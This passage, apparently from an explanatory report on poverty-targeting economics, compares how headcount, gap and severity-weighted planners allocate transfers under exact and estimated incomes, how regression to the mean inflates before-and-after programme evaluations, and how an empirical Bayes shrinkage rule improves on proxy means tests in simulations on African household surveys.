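| Everything to the poorest | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0.058 |
| In proportion to shortfall | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0.051 |
| Levelling from the bottom | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0.042 |

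A severity-weighted planner already obeys both constraints, so neither affects it. For a gap planner, each constraint rules out some of the tied plans, including the one that leaves the two poorest with nothing, but leaves others tied. Even under the stronger constraint, the planner could give the poorest villager anything from 27.9, the proportional payment, to the whole 75.

The stronger constraint produces the proportional plan when combined with an FGT power between 0 and 1. Such a planner favors those nearest the line, so it gives the poorest only what the constraint requires, which is the same fraction of their shortfall as everyone else gets. In Subramanian's example of three people at 10, 30 and 40, the payments are about 22.9, 11.4 and 5.7. A severity-weighted planner would pay 30, 10 and 0, leaving all three at 40.

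Proportional payments have some appeal as a compromise because every poor person gets something and the poorest get the most. They are also easy to explain, since everyone gets the same percentage of what they lack. In the village that is about 35 percent, which takes the poorest person from 20 to about 48, compared with 65 under levelling. An agency that wants this result would be safer writing the percentage rule into the programme directly than relying on a constraint to counteract a score that favours the people nearest the line.

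## What does each planner do when it can only estimate people's incomes?

Almost no government knows what each of its poor households consumes. National surveys collect this information in detail, but they typically reach between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* Asking everyone would be expensive, and households would have a reason to understate what they have if they knew their payments depended on their answers. So for most people the planner has only facts that an official can check, such as the material of the roof, the number of children and whether there is a refrigerator.

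The planner uses a survey to see how incomes vary among households with the same known characteristics. This gives it a range of possible incomes for each person and a probability for each income. It can't distinguish between two people with the same characteristics, so it gives them the same transfer.

When it can only estimate incomes, the headcount planner still favours people near the line, and it may pay them far more than they seem to need. The gap planner had many equally good plans when it knew every income, but with estimates it has a single best plan, which favours whoever is most likely to be poor.

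### Why an average is not enough

The usual approach, the proxy means test, reduces each household's range of possible incomes to one number. It uses facts about the household to predict its average consumption, then pays a fixed amount to every household whose prediction falls below a cutoff. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* points out that this procedure has no formal link to minimising any measure of poverty.

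Suppose the line is 100 and the predicted income is 110 for both a clerk and a farmer. The typical error, measured as the standard deviation, is 5 for clerks and 40 for farmers. Errors follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people have incomes within one typical error of their prediction. The clerk has a 2 percent chance of being poor and the farmer a 40 percent chance, but a proxy means test treats them alike.

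De Wachter and Galiani (2001), in *Optimal Income Support Targeting*, proposed using the whole range of incomes a household might have. For each household and each possible payment, their method calculates the expected gain in welfare and subtracts the payment multiplied by a weight that is the same for everyone. Each household gets the payment with the highest result, and the planner sets the weight so that total payments fit the budget. The method can also choose the sizes of the payments, which a proxy means test fixes in advance.

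Earlier methods were harder to use. De Wachter and Galiani note that Martin Ravallion and Kalvin Chao's 1989 method calculated a separate payment for every combination of facts about a household. Three facts with ten possible values each would require 1,000 payments. De Wachter and Galiani's method assumes that an extra unit of income never does more good for a richer household than for a poorer one. The gap and the squared gap satisfy that assumption, but the headcount does not.

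### Expected crossings

A headcount planner that only has estimates cannot determine who will end up at or above the line, but it can add up each person's chance of ending up there. The total is the expected number of people at or above the line. From here on, "expected crossings" means this total, although it includes some people who were already above the line.

If F(y) is the chance that a person's income is below y, a transfer of t gives that person a chance of 1 − F(z − t) of reaching the line. With bell-shaped errors, this chance follows an S-shaped curve as the transfer grows. For someone with an estimated income of 60 and an error of 10, it rises like this:

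| Transfer | Chance of reaching 100 | Gain from the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

When the headcount planner can only estimate incomes, partial help has some value to it, which it never had with exact incomes, but that value is close to zero for a very poor person. The first 10 units achieve almost nothing. Each further unit is worth more than the one before until the person's estimated income plus the transfer reaches the line, and less after that.

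A second person has an estimated income of 90, with the same error of 10, and the planner now has 40 to spend. If the estimates were exact, the planner could lift this person over the line with 10, and the other 30 would lift no one else. With an error of 10, that payment gives the person only an even chance of crossing the line, so the planner gives them more.

| Payments to 90 and 60 | Chance for 90 | Chance for 60 | Expected crossings | Expected total shortfall |
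|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 50.8 |
| 40 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| 0 and 40 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 14.8 |
| 5 and 35 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 14.0 |

The headcount planner gives all 40 to the person estimated at 90. The last 10 raises that person's chance of being above the line only from 97.7 to 99.9 percent, but the same 10 would raise the other person's chance from practically zero to 0.1 percent. If the planner knew incomes exactly, it would have money left over. Here it spends that money in case the first person is still below the line, though they probably aren't. Only about 11 of the 40 goes towards closing anyone's shortfall.

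### The density rule

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* works out the general form of the headcount planner's best plan. It treats people with the same facts as a group and assumes that there is a finite number of groups, that no transfer exceeds the line, and that every income between zero and the line is possible in every group, with no lump of people at any one income. Each group's transfer must then be one of three things:

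1. nothing
2. the full line, which guarantees a crossing even for someone with no income
3. an amount in between, at which the density of people about to cross is the same as in every other group that gets an in-between amount.

The density of people about to cross is the extra share of a group that one more unit of money per person would lift over the line, which is the slope of the S-shaped curve. If two groups with in-between payments had different densities, the planner could lift more people over the line by moving a little money from the lower-density group to the higher-density one.

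Equal densities do not guarantee a good plan. In the example, payments of 5 and 35 raise both estimates to 95, which makes the densities equal but produces the fewest expected crossings of any way to spend the whole 40. Both people are on the part of the curve that is getting steeper, so the planner does better by concentrating its money on one of them.

A planner also cannot find the best plan by giving each unit of money to whoever gains most from it. With a budget of 60, this method would give the first 50 to the person at 90 and the last 10 to the person at 60, for 1.00 expected crossings. Giving 15 to the person at 90 and 45 to the person at 60 would raise that to 1.38. The method misses this plan because the person at 60 needs a lot of money before another unit adds much to their chance of crossing the line.

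The planner therefore has to compare whole payments. With bell-shaped errors, a given density can occur twice for each group, once as the curve rises and once as it falls, so the planner has at most four payments to consider for each group. It must choose exactly one per group without exceeding the budget. This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem, a version of the knapsack problem that arose earlier with households of different sizes.

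Finding an exact solution can take impractically long when there are many groups, so the study solves an easier version in which a lottery can split a group between two payments. Its solution leaves a poverty rate no higher than the best plan without lotteries would. The program repeats the calculation for many values of the common density and keeps the best result.

A small increase in the budget can also change the best plan abruptly. In the two-person example, the person at 90 gets the whole budget if it is below 50. At exactly 50, every split gives the same score. Above 50, the planner raises both people to the same estimated level. Increasing the budget from 49 to 51 therefore cuts the payment to the person at 90 from 49 to 10.5 and raises the payment to the person at 60 from nothing to 40.5.

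### The gap planner equalises risk

A unit of money reduces the total shortfall only if the recipient is still poor, so the expected reduction is the chance that they are. The gap planner gives each unit to the person most likely to still be poor. Each unit lowers that person's chance of being poor, and the planner continues until the money runs out.

Everyone who receives something ends up with the same risk of remaining poor, and everyone who gets nothing already had a risk no higher than that. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* expresses the rule as a formula:

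t(x) = z − q(x) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the facts the planner has about a person, and q(x) is a quantile, the income that a fraction p of people with those facts fall below. The planner uses the same p for everyone and chooses it so that the transfers use up the budget. A person who gets z − q(x) remains poor only if their income was below q(x), which has probability p.

In the two-person example, p is 0.69. About 69 percent of people like the person at 90 have incomes below 95, and about 69 percent of people like the person at 60 have incomes below 65. The planner therefore pays them 5 and 35. Each person has a 31 percent chance of crossing the line, and the expected total shortfall is 14.0, the lowest of any plan.

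Uncertainty also gives the gap planner a reason to choose between plans that tie when incomes are exact. Suppose the incomes of the ten villagers are estimates with an error of 10. With a budget of 75, the gap planner now pays 45, 25 and 5 to the three poorest, the same amounts the severity-weighted planner paid with exact incomes. Paying people near the line risks wasting money on someone who is really above it, while paying the person with an estimated income of 20 is almost certain to reduce a shortfall. Among the six villagers whose estimates are below the line, the expected total shortfall is about 143 under this plan and 156 under the plan that starts with those nearest the line.

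The gap planner evens out people's estimated incomes only when everyone's error is the same. Suppose two people have estimates of 90, but the error is 10 for one and 30 for the other. The person with the small error has an 84 percent chance of being poor and the other has a 63 percent chance, so the gap planner gives the first 6.7 of any budget to the person with the small error. With 40 to spend, it gives that person 15 and the other 25, because the person with the large error needs a bigger payment to be reasonably safe from poverty.

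The severity-weighted planner would start with the person whose income estimate has the large error. Under the squared gap, a unit of money is worth twice the person's expected shortfall, which is 17.6 for the large error and 10.8 for the small one. The power to which the gap is raised can matter when errors differ, although it made no difference when the planner knew all the incomes.

### Paying whole regions

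In the 1980s, economists studied a simpler version of this problem in which the planner knows only each person's group, such as their region, and how incomes are distributed within each group. Everyone in a group gets the same payment.

Besley and Kanbur (1990) explain in *The Principles of Targeting* which region a gap planner should help first. If everyone in a region gets one dollar, only the dollars that go to poor residents reduce the gap, so the share of the money that reduces it is the region's poverty rate. To reduce the national gap, the planner should therefore rank regions by their poverty rates and ignore the size of their gaps.

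This is a case of a general rule that Ravi Kanbur derived in 1987. Dasgupta and Kanbur (2003), in *Community and Anti-Poverty Targeting*, restate the rule that a planner reducing the FGT measure with power α should give the next unit of money to the group with the highest value of the measure with power α − 1. A gap planner therefore gives it to the group with the highest headcount measure, and a squared-gap planner to the group with the highest gap measure. The rule applies to small payments that lift nobody over the line. If the planner divides a larger budget optimally between groups, the measure with power α − 1 is equal across them.

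For example, suppose the poverty line is 100. On the coast, half the people are poor, and each is 10 below the line. In the hills, a fifth of the people are poor, and each is 60 below it.

| | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gap index | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Squared-gap index | 0.005 | 0.072 |

The gap planner starts with the coast, where 50 cents of each dollar reaches a poor person, even though the hills have a larger gap. The squared-gap planner starts with the hills. A gap planner does not always begin where poverty is deepest, because helping a group's poor members is expensive when the group also has many non-poor members whom the planner cannot tell apart from them.

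Kanbur's rule does not cover the headcount, because it would need a measure with a power of −1, and the family does not include one. The planner that counts people above the line instead uses the density of people just below it.

The same reasoning applies to food subsidies. Besley and Kanbur report that a planner trying to reduce the gap should favour the foods of which the poor consume the largest share. The benefits of dividing people into groups vary widely. Besley and Kanbur cite calculations by Ravallion and Chao that an untargeted budget would have to be almost 40 percent larger in the Philippines, and about 2 percent larger in Bangladesh, to achieve the same result as one targeted by sector, such as urban or rural. Using more facts to form smaller groups improves the targeting but costs more to administer, and some people may move or otherwise change their circumstances to qualify.

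Group membership can also affect how much a transfer helps someone. Dasgupta and Kanbur consider communities that share a good outsiders cannot use, such as a village well or irrigation ditches. They find that the best plan may favour poor members of the richer community, because a transfer can improve their lives more. The standard rules leave this out because they treat people with the same income as equally well off.

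### When the poorer group comes first

Weak equity, the test that the headcount rule failed with exact incomes, is harder to apply to estimates because it is less obvious who counts as poorer. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* counts one group as poorer than another if, for every level of income, its members are at least as likely to be below that level. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. As before, the poorer group must get at least as much per person from any increase in the budget.

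The headcount planner fails this test in the two-person example. The person at 60 is more likely than the person at 90 to be below any given income, but gets nothing when the budget rises from zero to 40.

The study proves two general results. Both assume that, whatever is known about a person, every income between zero and the line is possible and incomes are spread smoothly.

**Theorem 1.** If a loss function never rises with income, is bounded, has a finite total over all incomes, and is not convex, then there is some population in which the best plan is not weakly equitable.

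**Theorem 2.** In every population, there is exactly one best plan, and it is weakly equitable, if either of these conditions holds:

- the loss is an FGT measure with a power of at least 1, and the budget per person is positive but less than the line
- the loss decreases with income, is strictly convex and differentiable, and has a lower bound, and the budget is positive.

The headcount isn't convex, because an extra unit of income leaves the loss unchanged for someone far below the line but can remove all of it for someone just short of the line.

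The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a population where half the people have one income and half have a higher one, chosen so that an extra unit reduces the loss more at the higher income. If the budget is small enough, the best plan gives all of it to the richer half. Spreading each half's incomes into a narrow bell curve makes the planner slightly uncertain but barely changes the best plan. If the loss has a sudden jump, as the headcount does, the proof first smooths out the jump.

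Theorem 1 is consistent with a headcount planner helping poorer groups first in some populations. Suppose two people have estimated incomes of 120 and 105, each with an error of 10, and the line is 100. The person at 105 is more likely to be just below the line, so the headcount planner would help that person first. If everyone's estimate is above the line and the errors are equal, each unit of money given to a person adds less to their chance of being above the line than the unit before. The headcount planner therefore raises the lowest estimates first, as the gap planner does. Everyone's estimate could easily be above the line in a country where poverty is rare and the available facts predict income poorly.

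Theorem 2 also has limits. It protects groups rather than individual families, so a very poor family that inherited a solid house will still get whatever the planner pays to people with solid houses. The theorem also does not apply to groups that the definition cannot rank. The hills have more people below 50 and the coast has more below 95, so neither region counts as poorer, and a gap planner can start with the coast without breaking the rule.

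### The worst subgroup's poverty rate

The plan that minimises the gap also makes the highest poverty rate in any subgroup as low as possible, where a subgroup is all the people who share the same facts. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves this as Lemma 3, under the same assumption about incomes and with a budget per person between zero and the line.

To keep every subgroup's poverty rate at or below p, the planner must pay each member of a subgroup at least z − q(x), where q(x) is the income that a fraction p of the subgroup falls below. Paying exactly that amount is the cheapest way to meet the target, so at the lowest p the budget allows, the payments follow the gap planner's formula.

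In the two-person example, each person stands for a subgroup. The gap planner leaves both subgroups with a poverty rate of 69 percent, while the headcount planner leaves one at about 0.1 percent and the other at almost 100 percent. Giving all 40 to the subgroup at 60 would leave rates of 84 and 50 percent.

A planner can therefore reach the gap planner's plan using only poverty rates, if it looks at the highest rate instead of the average. This makes the gap easier to defend to an official who cares only about the headcount. But the guarantee covers only subgroups that the planner's facts can distinguish. If those facts leave out ethnicity, an ethnic minority could still have a much higher poverty rate than the lemma's bound. The lemma also gives a subgroup of 50 people the same protection as one of 5 million.

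### Better predictions can sharpen triage

Triage means directing help to where it will achieve the most, even if some people in great need get none. The two-person example suggests that a headcount planner does more triage as its information improves. The next table keeps the estimates at 90 and 60 and the budget at 40, and changes only the size of the error.

| Error | Expected crossings if 90 gets all | If 60 gets all | Difference |
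|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

In every row, the headcount planner gives everything to the person at 90. When the error is 40, it would switch to the person at 60 if getting that person over the line counted just 9 percent more than getting the person at 90 over it. When the error is 10, it would switch only if getting the person at 60 over the line counted 68 percent more.

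With poor information, the planner can't rule out that the person estimated at 60 is really close to the line, or that the person estimated at 90 is already above it. Better information removes both doubts, and with them most of the reason to help the person who looks poorer. This suggests that more accurate predictions can make a headcount planner neglect the deeply poor more consistently, though that is an inference from a simple example, not an empirical finding. In practice, a better prediction method would change the estimates as well as their errors, and many planners also have to correct for noise by shrinking unusual estimates towards the average.

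The gap planner pays 5 and 35 in every row of the table. When two people's errors are equal, the size of the errors doesn't affect how it divides the 40.

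## How much of the rise in the count would have happened without help?

Suppose an agency surveys a district, pays everyone whose measured income is just below the line, and surveys the same people a year later. Many of them will now be above the line. Some would have got there without the money, because their first measurement happened to be too low and their second was not.

The calculations with estimated incomes assumed that people with an estimate of 60 have an average income of 60. This assumption doesn't hold for raw measurements, or readings, because people with unusually low readings have true incomes that are, on average, higher than their readings.

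### Why unusual readings drift back

Suppose the line is 100, and true incomes in the district follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a spread (standard deviation) of 20. Each reading is a person's true income plus an error that is unrelated to income, averages zero and has a spread of 10.

A reading of 95 can come from a true income of 105 with an error of −10, or from a true income of 85 with an error of +10. The two errors are equally likely, but incomes of 105 are about three and a half times as common as incomes of 85 because they are closer to the mean. A reading of 95 is therefore more often too low than too high.

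The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation in readings is real. The variance, which is the square of the spread, is 400 for true incomes and 100 for errors, so it is 500 for readings. The best straight-line prediction of income from a reading has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the readings. Since errors are unrelated to income, the covariance is just the variance of true incomes. The slope is 400/500, or 0.8. Statisticians call this ratio the reliability of the measurement. When incomes and errors both follow bell curves, the straight line gives the exact expected income:

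expected true income = mean + reliability × (reading − mean)

For a reading of 95, this is 120 + 0.8 × (−25) = 100. For a reading of 60, it is 72.

True incomes still vary among people with the same reading, with a variance of (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80. The next reading adds a new error with a variance of 100, so second readings have a standard deviation of √180, or about 13.4, around the expected income. People who first measured 95 have an expected income of 100, so half of them will measure 100 or more next time, even with no help and no change in their incomes. For people who first measured 60, the line is 28 above their expected income, and only about 2 percent will reach it.

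### What a before-and-after count shows

A transfer of 5 to someone who measured 95 raises the expected second reading to 105 and the chance of measuring at or above the line to about 65 percent. Everyone in this group started below the line, so a before-and-after count shows a rise of about 65 percentage points, of which the transfer caused about 15.

The next table gives each person exactly their measured shortfall. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

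| First reading | Transfer | At or above the line next time without help | With the transfer | Caused by the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| 90 | 10 | 38% | 67% | 29 points |
| 80 | 20 | 19% | 72% | 54 points |
| 60 | 40 | 2% | 81% | 80 points |

A unit of money is about one and a half times as effective at 95 as at 60, but a before-and-after count makes it look more than six times as effective. A headcount planner already favors people near the line, and an agency that learned from these records would make that preference much stronger than the headcount justifies.

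The other scores also overstate the effect of help, but by less. Without help, someone who measured 60 has an expected squared shortfall of about 963 at the next reading, down from 1,600. With a transfer of 40, it would be about 17. Around 40 percent of the apparent improvement would therefore have appeared without the transfer, compared with more than three quarters of the apparent crossings at 95. The headcount overstates the effect more because its planner picks people whom a small measurement error can carry across the line, and because the headcount treats each crossing as a complete success.

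Noise also hides part of the transfer's effect. Among people who measured 95, the 5 units raise the share whose true income is at or above the line from 50 to 71 percent, a gain of 21 points. The second readings show a gain of only 15 points because they also contain errors.

About 36 percent of the people who measure below the line will measure at or above it next time even if their incomes don't change. An equal number of others will move the opposite way, so the measured poverty rate of the whole district stays at about 19 percent. An agency sees a false rise when it follows only the people it chose for their low readings, as programmes usually do when they report on their own recipients.

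The direction of the drift depends on where the average lies. In a poorer district with a mean of 80 and the same spreads, a reading of 95 is unusually high, and the expected true income of someone with that reading is 92. People with that reading will on average measure lower next time, but about 28 percent of them would still measure above the line without help, because a new measurement error can push their reading over it. A transfer of 5 raises this to 41 percent, so about two thirds of the apparent crossings would have happened without the transfer.

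### False exits from poverty in real surveys

Nigeria's General Household Survey covered the same households in three waves between 2010 and 2016. Burger, Prinsloo and Jolliffe (2025) followed 4,217 of them in *Persistent transitions and chronic poverty in Nigeria*, using the $2.15 poverty line. Nearly 40 percent of the households that were poor in the first wave had left poverty by the second, although about 30 percent of all the households were poor in each wave.

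The third wave suggests otherwise. If those exits had lasted and others had followed at a similar pace, far more of the original poor should have been out of poverty by then, but the share was still about 39 percent. Similarly, about a third of the difference in consumption between any two households seemed to disappear from one wave to the next. At that rate, 56 percent should have disappeared after two intervals, but only 35 percent had. Measurement error would produce this pattern, because it makes readings move back towards the average once but not again.

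Burger and colleagues estimated that the survey put about 9.5 percent of households on the wrong side of the line in each wave. When they allowed for this error, the estimated exit rate fell from 36 to 13 percent, and the estimated share of people who were poor in all three waves rose from 14 to 20 percent. When they let the error rate differ between poor and non-poor households, the estimated exit rate fell to 3.5 percent.

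These estimates cover lasting exits. The method treats brief changes as errors, so it would count a family that really escaped poverty for one wave and then fell back as misclassified. The true number of exits, including short ones, could be higher.

The problem also occurs outside poor countries. Using South Korean data, Lee, Ridder and Strauss found in *estimation of poverty transition matrices with noisy data (replication data)* that roughly 45 percent of poor households were measured as non-poor the next time. Once they removed measurement error, the figure was between 26 and 31 percent.

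Neither study evaluated a programme. An agency that had paid all these households and then counted exits could have claimed every one of them.

### Finding out what the help did

The most dependable correction is to compare recipients with people who had the same starting readings but got no help. If the agency measures 400 people at 95 and pays 200 of them, chosen at random, about 130 of the recipients and about 100 of the others should measure at or above the line next time. The difference of 30 people, or 15 percentage points, is the transfers' effect on the count.

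A trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how much this comparison can matter. The programme sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to patients who were often in hospital, to try to reduce their hospital stays. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020) randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Each had been in hospital at least once in the six months before the stay during which they enrolled.

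Patients in the programme were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But admissions fell just as fast among patients who received usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the programme's patients had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of the usual-care group. The trial could not exclude a small benefit, but it ruled out a reduction in readmissions of more than about six percentage points.

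Choosing a different starting period could even reverse the apparent result. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, the programme's patients seemed to have become 29 percentage points more likely to go into hospital.

These patients really were very ill when they enrolled, as their hospital records showed, and many then recovered somewhat. A temporary crisis distorts a before-and-after count in the same way as a measurement error, but help is worth more to people in a real crisis. A payment in the year of a failed harvest may matter a great deal to a family that would have been back above the line the next year anyway. Neither a before-and-after count nor a comparison of later poverty rates would show that benefit.

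Where withholding help is hard to defend, an agency can delay it. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial with a similar group of patients, staggers the start of the programme so that everyone first goes untreated for two to eight months, and the researchers can measure the drift in that time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* also recommends using untreated periods or a control group to show how much of a change would occur anyway.

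Another approach is to choose people on one reading and judge the programme against a second, taken before the money arrives. People chosen for a first reading of 95 will average 100 on the second, and half of them will already be at or above the line. If 65 percent are at or above it after the transfer, the rise is 15 percentage points. For trials of pain treatments, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends repeated measurements before treatment to measure patients' initial symptoms better. The method works only if the errors in the readings are independent. A household that always forgets to report the same source of income will look just as poor the second time, and a household in a bad year may not have recovered by then.

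An agency that has already used a fixed cutoff and has no control group can use a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just below the cutoff with cases just above it. Chile's 900 Schools Program gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. In *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) showed that temporary noise in those averages led conventional methods to overstate the effects of such programmes, and they used this design to correct for it. Schools just below and just above the cutoff have nearly the same scores, so their results should drift by nearly the same amount, and a jump in later results at the cutoff is due to the programme.

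This design needs a point where the amount of help jumps. The poverty line doesn't provide one if people get exactly their measured shortfall, because those just below it get almost nothing. A headcount planner with a limited budget creates a jump further down, at its critical income, below which it pays nothing. A severity-weighted planner creates no jump, since its payments rise gradually from zero. An agency that uses a severity-weighted planner would do better to plan for a randomised comparison from the start.

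Short-term results can mislead even when the records are accurate. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) studied the US standards for local agencies under the Job Training Partnership Act. They found that the short-run measures used to judge the agencies were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run impact. They also found that cream skimming, where an agency selects applicants who will score well, had little effect on efficiency in either direction. A count can therefore be a poor guide to what a programme achieved even when the choice of participants wasted little money.

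### The severity-weighted planner chases extreme readings

A planner that squares shortfalls starts with the lowest readings, and these tend to have the largest errors. In the district with a mean of 120, the average error is −5 for a reading of 95 and −12 for a reading of 60.

If all readings are equally reliable, correcting for this leaves the order of need unchanged but narrows the differences. Two people with readings of 60 and 80 have expected incomes of 72 and 88. With a budget of 20, a planner that took the readings as exact would give everything to the first person. With the corrected figures, it would give 18 to the first person and 2 to the second, bringing both to an expected income of 90.

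When some readings are noisier than others, people's order by expected income can also differ from their order by reading. Suppose the planner has 20 to spend, Ann's reading is 50 with an error of 20, and Ben's is 60 with an error of 5. The reliability is 0.5 for Ann and 0.94 for Ben, so Ann's expected income is 85 and Ben's is about 63.5.

| Plan | Paid to Ann | Paid to Ben | Ann's expected income afterwards | Ben's expected income afterwards |
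|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings taken as exact | 15 | 5 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Readings corrected | 0 | 20 | 85 | 83.5 |

If the planner treats the readings as exact, it gives most of the money to the person who is probably much less poor. A rule that treats readings as exact is called a plug-in rule, and most targeting programmes use one.

### Why the plug-in rule can always be improved

Yamin proves that the plug-in rule is inadmissible, meaning that another rule with the same data and budget never has a higher expected loss, whatever people's incomes are, and has a lower one in at least some cases. The loss is the squared one described earlier, which also penalises raising anyone above the line. The proof assumes at least two households, independent bell-shaped errors of known size, and incomes between zero and some upper limit, however high.

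The argument relies on a theorem from statistical decision theory. Under these conditions, an admissible rule must be the best response to some set of beliefs about incomes held before the readings arrive. So if the plug-in rule is not the best response to any such beliefs, it is inadmissible.

With squared loss, a planner should, whatever its beliefs, calculate each household's expected shortfall given the readings, then level up from the bottom as if those expected shortfalls were exact. The remaining uncertainty adds an amount to the expected loss that no transfer can change. If two households both receive money and the budget is tight, their payments therefore differ by exactly the difference in their *expected* shortfalls, whereas under the plug-in rule they differ by exactly the difference in their *measured* shortfalls. The two rules can agree only if these differences are always equal.

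The difference between two expected shortfalls cannot equal the difference between the two measured shortfalls over any range of readings, however small. Because the errors are bell-shaped, expected shortfalls vary so smoothly with the readings that if the two differences were equal over one range, they would be equal for all readings. Suppose the line is 100 and incomes lie between 0 and 300. Expected shortfalls then lie between −200 and 100, so no two can differ by more than 300. But errors have no limit, so two measured shortfalls could differ by 1,000. So a rule that passes on the whole measured difference cannot be the best one under any beliefs.

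The proof shows that a better rule exists but does not identify it. The James–Stein theorem of 1961 gives an explicit way to improve on raw measurements by shrinking them. But as Yamin points out, more accurate estimates of shortfalls do not automatically lead to better transfers, because the budget and the ban on negative payments also constrain the transfers.

### Shrinking the estimates before spending the money

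Yamin's alternative is an empirical Bayes rule, so called because it estimates its starting beliefs from the data. The planner has a predicted income for each household and a standard error, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It then takes three steps:

1. Find the distribution of incomes across all households that best explains the predictions, given their standard errors.
2. Use that distribution to calculate each household's expected shortfall.
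3. Divide the budget by levelling up from the bottom, using the expected shortfalls in place of the predicted ones.

If the distribution in the first step were a bell curve, the second step would be the regression formula above, with a separate reliability for each household. Yamin's method does not assume a particular shape for the distribution.

As the number of households grows, the rule's expected loss approaches that of a planner who knows the true distribution. Small errors in the expected shortfalls can change who gets paid, but only among households near the cutoff, where the sums are small. The guarantee assumes that households' prediction errors are independent, but in a typical proxy means test they are not, because every prediction uses the same estimated coefficients. Yamin leaves that case open and tests the rule by simulation.

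The simulations used household surveys from nine African countries and set each country's line so that about 40 percent of people were poor. In each of 500 rounds per country, the planner was given the consumption of 500 households and used this data to build a proxy means test, which predicted consumption for the rest. Its budget was 0.5 percent of the line per person, enough to fill 3.3 to 5.2 percent of the total shortfall.

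Yamin compared three rules. Two were plug-in rules, one based on ordinary regression and the other on XGBoost, a more flexible machine-learning method. The third, the empirical Bayes rule, started from the same ordinary regression. The bottom row of the table shows each rule's improvement as a share of the improvement a planner with exact data could achieve.

| Average over nine countries | Plug-in, regression | Plug-in, XGBoost | Empirical Bayes |
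|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people who get a payment | 7.0% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Budget that fills shortfalls | 70.1% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| Budget that takes poor recipients past the line | 10.6% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Budget paid to people who were not poor | 19.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Budget left unspent | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Share of possible improvement | 14.6% | 20.7% | 24.5% |

The empirical Bayes rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the plug-in rule that used the same predictions. It could also reduce the poverty gap by the same amount with 6.7 percent less money. This saving is the better measure of the correction's value, since many of the additional recipients got only small payments. The saving was smallest in Tanzania, at 1.9 percent, which Yamin estimates would have come to about $2.6 million a year for the country's main cash programme at its 2015 size. The agency would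 not need to collect new data.

The rule spread roughly the same amount of help over more of the deeply poor. Among people living on less than half the line, the share who received something rose from 12.1 to 19.6 percent, but the rule filled only 2.8 percent of their combined shortfall, slightly less than the 3.0 percent under the plug-in rule.

The correction cannot add information that the predictions lack. In Ethiopia, the facts in the proxy means test explained only about 12 percent of the variation in consumption, and all three rules did worse under Yamin's loss than giving no money. The empirical Bayes rule did much less damage than the regression-based plug-in rule, partly because it left about a third of the budget unspent. In Nigeria, where the same facts explained 48 percent of the variation, the empirical Bayes rule raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 50.0 to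 58.7 percent.

The advantage was also largest when the planner had only 250 households to learn from, and it shrank as the number rose to 1,000. The standard errors measure uncertainty about the average consumption of households with the same characteristics, not how far a particular household differs from others like it. A larger survey reduces that uncertainty by itself, so a government with a survey of 20,000 households might gain less than these simulations suggest.

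The ranking of the two rules reverses on the headcount. The regression-based plug-in rule lifted more people over the poverty line than the empirical Bayes rule did, because its large payments were more often enough to get a recipient over it. An agency that judged the two rules by the poverty rate would therefore keep the plug-in rule. The empirical Bayes rule, however, lifted more people above half the poverty line.

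## What do planners trained on real household surveys do?

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* applies its formulas for the two planners to household surveys from 34 countries. When planners learn from these surveys, bringing extreme poverty down to 1 percent costs about four times what it would if they knew every income. The planner that minimises the gap also reaches a low poverty rate slightly more cheaply than the planner that minimises the rate.

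### The surveys and the rules of the test

The researchers looked for countries where more than 10 percent of people are extremely poor, or where more than 1 percent of the world's extremely poor people live. They kept those with a recent, public and nationally representative consumption survey that was likely to cover at least 1,000 poor households. They made a few exceptions, such as Bangladesh, which they included because of its size although they expected it to fall just short of 1,000. The resulting 34 countries contain 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. Their poverty rates run from 1 percent in Mexico to 84 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, using a line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The smallest survey covers about 3,000 households and the largest about 295,000.

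The planners could use only facts that an official could plausibly check. The researchers started with the kinds of facts that real proxy means tests have used, then dropped those that are hard to verify, such as total income, the age of the house and the use of fertiliser. They also left out ethnicity, religion and caste, which some real programmes have used, because these raise ethical and political questions. That left 40 to 420 facts per country.

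In each country, the researchers trained the planners on 60 percent of the households. The planners then set a payment for each household in the other 40 percent, using the checkable facts but not consumption. The researchers used the recorded consumption to work out who would still be poor after the payments.

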